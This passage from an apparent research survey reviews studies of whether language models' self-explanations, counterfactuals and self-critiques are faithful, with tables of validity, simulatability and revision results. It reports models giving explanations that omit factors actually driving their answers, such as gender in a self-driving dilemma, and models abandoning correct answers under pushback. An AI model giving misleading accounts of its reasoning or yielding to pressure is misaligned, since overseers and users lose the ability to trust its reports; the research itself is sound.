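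A second prompt first had the model list the parts of the problem behind its answer. With it, Mistral Small 24B's rate in a fresh context rose from 0% to over 70%. But the rate was only 1% when the experimenters added some randomness to the replies, so this gain looks fragile. The plain prompt, without added randomness, gave these results on four of the tasks:

| Model and task | Validity in a fresh context | Validity with the earlier conversation visible |
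|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, school mathematics | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, income | 67% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, film reviews | 92% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes-or-no decisions | 33% | 9% |

The last two rows show that counterfactuals sometimes looked worse when the model could see the earlier conversation. Seeing its first answer may have made the model more likely to repeat it, as in choice-supportive bias, but Dehghanighobadi and colleagues did not test this. Whether the earlier conversation makes counterfactuals look better or worse, checking them in that conversation does not show what the model would do if given only the new record.

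The very low figures for mathematics also call for caution, because a model could fail this test through poor mental arithmetic even if it knew itself well. The models had to give the answer without any working, and only one exact number counted as a success.

### Larger models and more human-looking edits

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and whether one statement followed from another, then tried to flip the label by editing the text as little as possible. The paper uses "faithfulness" for the share of successful flips, which is the same quantity as validity.

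| Family and task | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3, statements | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5, statements | 51.4% | 93.6% |

On average, each doubling in size added 11.9 percentage points to the flip rate.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. In the baseline prompt, they gave the model the text and its label and asked for the edit. In the chat-history prompt, they asked in the same conversation as the original judgement. In the rationale-guided prompt, they first had the model list the words that had caused the label, then let it change only those words. They measured how human the edits looked by calculating the share that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

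The rationale-guided prompt produced the highest share of edits on human-marked evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But its edits flipped the answer less often than the chat-history edits in 13 of the 20. The comparison with the baseline is less clear, since the rationale-guided edits flipped the answer more often in 11 of the 20. The lower flip rate is most consistent in Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, where the rationale-guided prompt had the lowest rate of the three on both tasks. For Qwen2.5 32B on film reviews, switching from the baseline to the rationale-guided prompt raised the share of edits on human-marked evidence from 42.5% to 60.2% and lowered the flip rate from 92.0% to 82.4%. A reader would probably find the rationale-guided edits more convincing, although they are worse predictions of what the model does.

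The three studies appear to disagree about the effect of scale. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but in their own results with the plain prompt, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

Much of the disagreement comes from the model sizes tested. The smallest model in Mayne and colleagues' study has 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at 1 billion, where models struggle with the task itself. The gains with size that Kalyvas and colleagues found also fade among the largest models. Between Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, the flip rate rose in three of the six combinations of task and prompt and fell in the other three.

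The tasks also require different abilities. Changing "dull" to "engaging" usually moves a review well past the decision boundary, so the model mainly needs to know what a positive review looks like. It may not need to treat the question as being about itself, since the baseline prompt calls the judge "the classifier". In a table of patients or houses, it is just as obvious which way to change the values, but the model also has to work out by how much.

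Finally, nobody knows the smallest edit to a film review that would change a model's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much of the text a model had changed, but not how much it had needed to change, so an edit that was larger than necessary still counted as a full success. Their results are good evidence that larger models are better at writing an input that gets the other answer, but not that larger models can identify the point at which the answer changes.

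### What a valid counterfactual leaves open

The two prompts in Mayne and colleagues' study tend to fail in different ways, and the difference matters to the clinician. If the model's counterfactual is that a pressure of 130 would have meant low risk, but a fresh run at 130 still gives "high risk", the counterfactual is false. A patient who worked to lower his pressure by ten points because of it would have been misled.

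If the model replies that it would have said low risk for a 30-year-old woman with the lowest possible blood pressure and cholesterol, the counterfactual is true but close to useless. Any doctor could have predicted it, and because it changes all four features together, it doesn't show which of them mattered for this man.

The reply of 110 is more useful than either. Because it changes only the pressure, a successful test also shows that the answer changes somewhere between 110 and 140. The clinician can then try 120 and 130 in fresh contexts. With the illustrative rule, 120 gives "low risk" and 130 gives "high risk", so two more runs narrow down the boundary that the model's reply did not give. An untested counterfactual is risky to act on but can be a good suggestion for what to test.

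Even a minimal counterfactual that passes the test shows only what the answer depends on. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example from real use. While explaining code that included a random-number function, Gemma 3 27B said the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An investigator model changed only the names of the function's two parameters, from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

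So the names caused the error, but the experiment doesn't show how. Gemma may have skipped the arithmetic because the names suggested a range, or it may have done the arithmetic correctly before the names overrode the result. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation.

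More counterfactuals would not remove this limit. For example, one program could assess patients in the heart-disease data by adding age, pressure and half the cholesterol, then comparing the total with 307. Another could look up each patient in a stored list of all 1,936 records and their answers. If the stored answers match the formula's, both programs give the same answer for every record and have the same minimal counterfactuals. "A pressure of 110 would have meant low risk" is then true of both programs, but "I added up the risk factors" is true only of the first. Researchers have to look inside a network or test it on inputs outside the list to find out which kind of program it resembles.

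### Asking what evidence would change the model's mind

People also ask models broader questions, such as "What evidence would change your mind?" about a drug or a historical claim. A direct test would have the model name the evidence in its own words, present it with that evidence in a fresh context, and check whether its answer changed. The three studies of self-generated counterfactuals didn't run this test. Their tasks had a fixed set of labels or a single number as the answer, which made a changed answer easy to recognise. Other recent work addresses parts of the problem.

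Karvonen and colleagues used real, open-ended conversations, but the investigator model wrote the changes, and the model under test only had to say whether each would alter its behaviour. They also tried cases with a planted hint. In one set, a user described a personal dispute and added an opinion about who was to blame, and the experimenters asked the model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. The correct answer was yes in half the cases. Without special training, Qwen3-8B always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no, so neither model's answers distinguished the cases where the opinion mattered from those where it didn't. After training on the results of thousands of such experiments, the small model recognised 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with 9% false alarms, but the large model still recognised only 11%.

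Models also seem poor at predicting when they will give in to pushback. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied. Across all nine evaluations, the models' predictions correlated at only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. A model that says it would change its mind only for strong evidence may therefore be describing how an assistant ought to behave.

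Choosing an experiment is closer to naming evidence that would change an answer. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and 16 possible experiments, and asked which to run next. They measured how much the first result reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis, in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gains one bit. Random choices gained 0.023 bits, and the best prompted model gained 0.062. A procedure that simulated each experiment's possible results and calculated the expected gain reached 0.155. The results show that models are mediocre at picking informative experiments. But Igoe and colleagues scored every choice using the beliefs of a separate, specially trained model, so the results don't show whether models know what would change their own beliefs.

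*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's stated beliefs and actions before and after it reads material or another agent tries to persuade it. To test answers to "What would change your mind?" this way, an experimenter would need to ask the model that question first and then supply the evidence it named.

Such a test would also need a control that the heart-disease case does not need. Models change their answers too readily when someone disagrees, even if that adviser is right no more often than a coin toss, and Igoe and colleagues found that frontier models' stated probabilities also moved further than the experimental results justified. If nearly any contrary evidence changes the answer, nearly any reply about what would change it will be valid. The experimenter would therefore also have to supply evidence that the model said would *not* change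 its answer, and check that the answer stayed the same.

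## Whether explanations help an observer predict the model

Clinicians are more likely to ask the model for its reasons than for a change that would flip its answer. Suppose it replies that the 60-year-old man is at high risk mainly because of his age and blood pressure. This reply doesn't include a changed record to test, but a colleague can use it to predict the model's other answers. If it is accurate, a patient who differs only in cholesterol will probably also get "high risk", while a 45-year-old may not. If the colleague predicts better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information about how the model behaves. Researchers call this simulatability.

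### The test and its score

The test needs a reference model, which gives answers and explanations, and a predictor, which tries to anticipate its answers. The predictor can be a person but is usually another language model, which is cheaper. There are four steps:

1. The reference model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The predictor reads the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the related one.
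3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation in view.
4. The reference model answers the related question separately, and the researchers score both predictions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* combines the two accuracies into one score, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 ≈ 0.33. The predictor is wrong 30 times in 100 without the explanations and 20 times with them, so they remove a third of its errors. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions less accurate.

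Testing whether explanations help requires a comparison without them, because a predictor can do well while ignoring the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that smaller classifiers gave to texts such as film reviews. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the text, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

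### The positive case

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the test to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical, three cover income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and one consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, the related question used a real record from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. The researchers preferred real records because editing one feature at a time can create impossible people, as when an earlier method produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

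Five predictor models made every kind of prediction, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. The first two rows below are the lowest and highest gains among the 18 models:

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
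| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped observers predict every model. The gain grew with size in the Qwen 3 family, but larger commercial models did no better than medium-sized open ones. Some of the remaining prediction errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. The researchers estimated that this randomness limits Qwen 3 32B to an NSG of 77.8%. It scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

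The score ignores whether the reference model is right, and no model was correct about more than 61% of the heart patients.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues explain in a summary of their paper why they think a test like this is needed. The best-known test of faithfulness puts a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence. Newer models often ignore such hints, so the test has become less informative, and Anthropic stopped using it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wanted to measure what explanations reveal without relying on hints to mislead the model. They argue that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, but that an explanation that conveys the model's criteria should help an observer predict its answers. They accept that today's explanations are imperfect but conclude that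 people should still use them.

### Explanations written by other models

To test whether any sensible explanation would help, whichever model wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question.

One pair of questions shows how the source of an explanation can matter. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a low-paid, entry-level saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low pay and junior position, given her age and degree. In the related question, she had a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer to the related question when they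 used that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they used the other model's.

Across the whole experiment, the difference was much smaller:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
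| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage appears in every model family and is too consistent to be chance. It holds even when the other model is stronger. The paper takes it as evidence of privileged access, and notes that Gemma 3 shows the advantage even though it has no hidden reasoning trace.

But explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though each of those models had explained only its own answer, which was the same as the reference model's. So most of what a predictor learns from an explanation seems to be general information about how models judge such cases.

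The small remainder also has explanations other than introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour in training. In some runs the model wrote its explanation before its answer, so the explanation may have influenced the answer, and the model may have written something similar before answering the related question. An outsider with more information might also close the gap. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on identical data about how changes to a prompt affected one of them, and the model learning about itself predicted no better than the other.

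### When explanations mislead

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Among the ten models for which the paper lists a rate, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (Qwen 3 0.6B), and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. An explanation counts even if no predictor was right before reading it, so these rates may include pairs that the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

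One case involved a self-driving car with failed brakes. It could continue into a barrier and kill its passengers, who were two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it could swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that "maintaining the current trajectory (when braking is unavailable) is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

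The model's explanation never mentioned gender, but both its choices spared the women. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question, after citing a similar principle against taking active measures. The researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so the switch could be random, though that is less likely because two models made it.

Overall, explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. They made some models' moral choices harder to predict, including those of Gemma 3 12B, which had an NSG of −30.4%.

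To see which features were associated with misleading explanations, the researchers divided the rate of highly misleading explanations when a feature changed between the two questions by the rate when it stayed the same. On the income questions, this relative risk was about 1.3 for occupation, either 1.4 or 1.60 for education (the paper gives both figures), and about 1.0 for race, sex and age. On the breast cancer questions, it was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the tumour's degree of malignancy, although malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers.

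The paper concludes that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant information, and that they are not generally hiding social bias. That fits the averages, but individual cases can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000. Its explanation discussed her occupation, hours, age, education and the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, Sonnet predicted that she earned less. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair can't show which one mattered.

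A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how much its explanations will help an observer predict it. Explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the reference model had reported high confidence, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low. The high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct. This pattern was consistent in the commercial models but not in the smaller open ones. It resembles Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right.

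### What people gain from explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the test with people as well as models. They took yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and used seven methods to turn each into a follow-up question. The 28 human participants saw GPT-4's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the follow-up.

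Explanations did far more to make participants feel that they understood GPT-4 than to help them predict it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but that they could also distract. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about police officers, then read an explanation saying that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than some other jobs. The participant switched to predicting that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and was wrong.

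Model judges gained much more, with accuracy rising by about 31 points for the weaker of two judges and 15 for the stronger. These gains are a poor guide to what people would learn, because the judges' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that explanations helped a stronger predictor less. They added 11.9 points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy but only 4.8 to Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini was more accurate without explanations (79.4%) than Qwen was with them (76.9%), although the researchers scored Gemini on a smaller sample. Explanations may therefore give a weak predictor knowledge that a strong one already has. For example, a cardiologist might learn less about the model from its explanation of an answer about heart disease than a layperson would.

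### Which kinds of explanation help

An explanation can come from a feature attribution method instead of the model itself. These methods alter parts of an input, measure how much the output changes, and rank the parts by influence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) puts such rankings into words and compares them with models' own explanations.

Three small open models answered questions about a passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched exactly:

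| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The rewritten attributions were more fluent than the templates but far less useful than a quoted sentence, another sign that an explanation can be pleasant to read without being informative.

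Chains of thought helped most, but largely because they contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. In one example, the second question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. That fact nearly reveals the answer, and a predictor could use it without learning anything about how the model decides.

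The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations written for the user helped an observer predict the Qwen 3 models more than their chains of thought did. The chains were about five times as long, and the prompt for the explanations included a specific request for the important factors.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's activations help an observer predict its behaviour. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It could also query one of three tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did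 change the behaviour, one tool's output stated that the feature caused it only 0.6% of the time. Researchers had found the same kinds of tools useful for uncovering behaviours deliberately trained into a model, so this result applies only to ordinary behaviour.

### From prediction to faithfulness

Like the imaginary risk formula, a false explanation can lead to correct predictions, and it can even earn a good NSG.

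Suppose the model judges heart risk by age, but its explanation mentions only blood pressure. In 65 of 100 test pairs, neither age nor blood pressure changes, and the model repeats its answer. In 15, both change in the same direction, and the answer flips. In the other 20, only one of them changes. A predictor that relies on the explanation gets the first 80 pairs right and the last 20 wrong. If it gets 70 right without the explanation, NSG is 0.33, the same as in the first example, even though the explanation gives the wrong cause.

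Much of the gain in this example comes from the 65 pairs in which nothing important changed. The explanation is wrong about pressure but right that other features don't matter, so it stops the predictor from expecting a change. In the real experiment, too, when the reference model had kept its answer, the predictors wrongly expected a different one less often with an explanation (12% to 20% of the time) than without one (17% to 39%). The paper describes this as explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. The explanations may do this by describing the model's criteria accurately, or merely by making a firm case for the original answer.

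The second possibility can't account for every gain. In Hong and Roth's January experiment, the judges had the opposite tendency and often repeated the model's first answer. Explanations generally made them less likely to do this, especially when that answer was wrong. But this result shows only that the explanations contained useful information. Hong and Roth state that better prediction does not make an explanation faithful to the model's decision process.

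Concentrating on the 20 pairs where age and blood pressure do not rise together can expose the false explanation in the example. Using real records avoids impossible patients, but the records may contain few such pairs because older patients tend to have higher blood pressure. Natural pairs show how well an explanation works on the cases a clinician is likely to see, while unusual pairs are better for distinguishing a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

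How much training seems to help also depends on the test questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. The predictor's score rose by about 35 points when the test was whether a planted cue had influenced the answer, but its accuracy rose by about 2 points on more varied follow-up questions.

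A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. In another dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 explained that it was picking the first option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but didn't help predict the next choice. The predictor may also have already guessed the real reasons, in which case a true explanation adds nothing.

### Why models can explain themselves usefully and still miss their own boundaries

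These results are compatible with models' failure to find the smallest change that would flip their answers, because the two tests require different levels of precision. Harry Mayne is the first author of the papers reporting both findings.

In the prediction test, the researchers chose the related record, and the predictor only had to say which of two answers the model would give. The researchers also sorted numbers into broad bands, so small differences in age or pressure usually disappeared. Knowing which features matter and in which direction is often enough for this test, but not for finding a minimal counterfactual, where a small error turns success into failure.

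Under the illustrative rule for heart risk, "his age and blood pressure are high" is a fair explanation of the man's result. A colleague who read it would expect "low risk" for a similar man with a pressure of 110, but could not tell from it that the answer changes between 130 and 120.

The boundary experiments are consistent with this, since models could usually flip their answers by making larger changes than necessary. That takes only a rough knowledge of what affects the answer. Many models share this knowledge, which may be why explanations borrowed from other models worked almost as well as a model's own in the prediction test.

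## What self-critique finds and what revision improves

When the clinician pastes the draft back and asks what is wrong with it, the model replies with a critique and a revision. People often also read into the reply an explanation of why the draft came out as it did. Any of the three can be right while the others are wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which GPT-3.5 misidentified the error in its draft but still revised it to the correct answer. Christina has invited 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice, by taking a quarter off the guest list and then multiplying the remaining 12 by 0.75, and answered $18. Told to find problems with this answer, it replied that it had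 been wrong to say that Christina needed 0.75 bags per guest, although that figure comes from the question, and that the calculation should allow for the guests who stay away, although it already did. Its revised calculation was correct, with 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags costing $24. Someone who checked only the final answer would conclude that the model had found its mistake.

### The critique-and-revise loop

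Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used self-critique to produce training data. Researchers gave a model prompts meant to draw out harmful text. In one example, the prompt requested help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify ways in which its response was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. When asked to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 written principles, and trained a new model on the results. A separate scoring model rated the responses as less harmful after each revision, but also as less helpful.

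Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI on critiques written by people. The models' main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. The researchers mainly wanted to help people check a model's work, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

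*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the method closest to the clinician's request. Without extra training, one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and feedback kept in its context. The paper reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but the gains were very uneven. With GPT-4, refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons with the originals, while the share of mathematics problems solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The average also mixes two kinds of score, and a 49-point lead in head-to-head comparisons is not equivalent to a 49-point rise in the share of problems solved.

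Madaan and colleagues attribute the poor result in mathematics to the critique. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

### Flaws a model can recognise but does not put into words

A clean critique doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no sign of a problem. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers, to judge with a yes or no whether an answer contained flaws, and to write critiques. They then compared its judgements with its critiques:

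1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. The researchers select the answer that the model's yes-or-no judgement rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. They also select the answer whose critique exposes the less serious flaw, with people deciding whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is.
4. They compare the quality of the two selected answers.

If a model's yes-or-no judgement selects better answers than its critiques do, the model can recognise something that its critiques don't convey. The judgement did better on the summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and a reading test. On the summaries, the gap was about as large for the biggest model as for the smallest.

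Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. But they also suggest that part of the gap may arise because the models' judgements pick up on the style of particular people in the training data whose answers tended to be weak. A model could then correctly judge an answer to be weak without having identified a specific flaw.

These are 2022 models with special training, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful. If a critique reports no problems, a clinician can also ask in several fresh contexts whether the draft contains a serious error, and count how often the answer is yes.

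### The arithmetic of revision

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong drafts that the revision corrects) and *d* the damage rate (the share of correct drafts that it spoils). Then

accuracy after revision = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*.

Revision helps only when (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pd*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, *r* is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and *d* is the share of correct drafts that it spoils. Suppose 70 of 100 drafts are correct, and revision repairs 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the correct ones. It repairs 6 drafts and spoils 7, which leaves 69 correct. The repair rate is twice the spoiling rate, but accuracy still falls slightly because there are more correct drafts to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

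Rearranging the condition gives *p* < *r* / (*r* + *d*). With these rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%. The same revision would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 62%.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, provide a real example. They ran one round of Self-Refine on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Their results convert to these rates:

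| Model | Right at first | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.4% | 33% | 65% | 33.7% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 corrected the same share of their errors. GPT-4o changed a larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had few correct answers to begin with, so its score nearly doubled, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by a third of the total. o3-mini's score did not improve, even though it corrected most of its errors.

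Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy even while it makes many correct answers wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics by 25.5 points but changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Both figures can be true only if at most about 63% of its first answers were right.

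Stronger models start with a higher *p*, so revision has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. Their remaining errors may also be harder to correct. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a separate study by Li found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

### The early negative results

In several early reports of successful self-correction, the experimenters checked each answer against the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong. This removed the damage term from the calculation because correct answers were never revised, so the score could not fall. In the worked example, the score would be 76 instead of 69.

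Huang and colleagues ran the loop both with and without the correct answers to guide it, for up to two rounds:

| Model and test | First answer | Revision guided by the correct answers | Revision without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

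Accuracy fell in every case where it had previously risen. The earlier gains may also owe little to critique. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model told up to twice that it was wrong could fix half of its errors by guessing among the options it hadn't tried. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%.

Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% on the common-sense questions after the first round, so it gave up at least about half of its correct answers. Models overreact to disagreement from an adviser, and GPT-3.5 reacted much the same way to its own criticism. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues told it to find problems with its answer. In one case, it reported a mistake in a correct calculation that a month's yogurt would cost $75.

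More neutral wording did not solve this. When one prompt told Llama 2 to assume that its answer could be either correct or incorrect and to report any serious problems, its mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round. A prompt that only asked it to verify the answer and explain reduced the score to 58.0%.

The comparison is also unfair if the critique prompt contains instructions that the first prompt lacked. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and feedback then pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, critique and revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and critique and revision reduced this to 75.1%. A clinician who wants the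 assessment to consider cholesterol should ask for that at the start.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found these two problems in many of the studies that reported positive results. It counts *Constitutional AI* among these studies because the first prompt did not ask for a harmless response. That objection doesn't affect the method's value for producing training data, but it means the improvement can't be credited to the critique.

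Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves in general tasks through prompting alone. They attributed the difficulty to the critique, because models revised well when given reliable feedback, such as the results of running code. They allowed for exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one by one.

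### Gains where answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models without giving them any outside feedback. Pooled over all models, revision improved the score on every benchmark, most of all on SAT. In a SAT puzzle, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only takes going through the clauses. These are some of the results, again converted to repair and damage rates:

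| Model and test | Right at first | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning problems | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning problems | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level exam questions | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

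On SAT, the models almost never changed a correct solution to a wrong one when revising. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 77% of its correct answers with wrong ones, yet its score rose slightly because so few of its answers had been correct to begin with. It seems to have been swapping one guess for another more than finding mistakes.

To test whether ease of checking explains the pattern, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers could be checked in each subtask of the reasoning benchmark. The average gain from revision correlated 0.65 with this rating and 0.54 with how much reasoning a subtask required.

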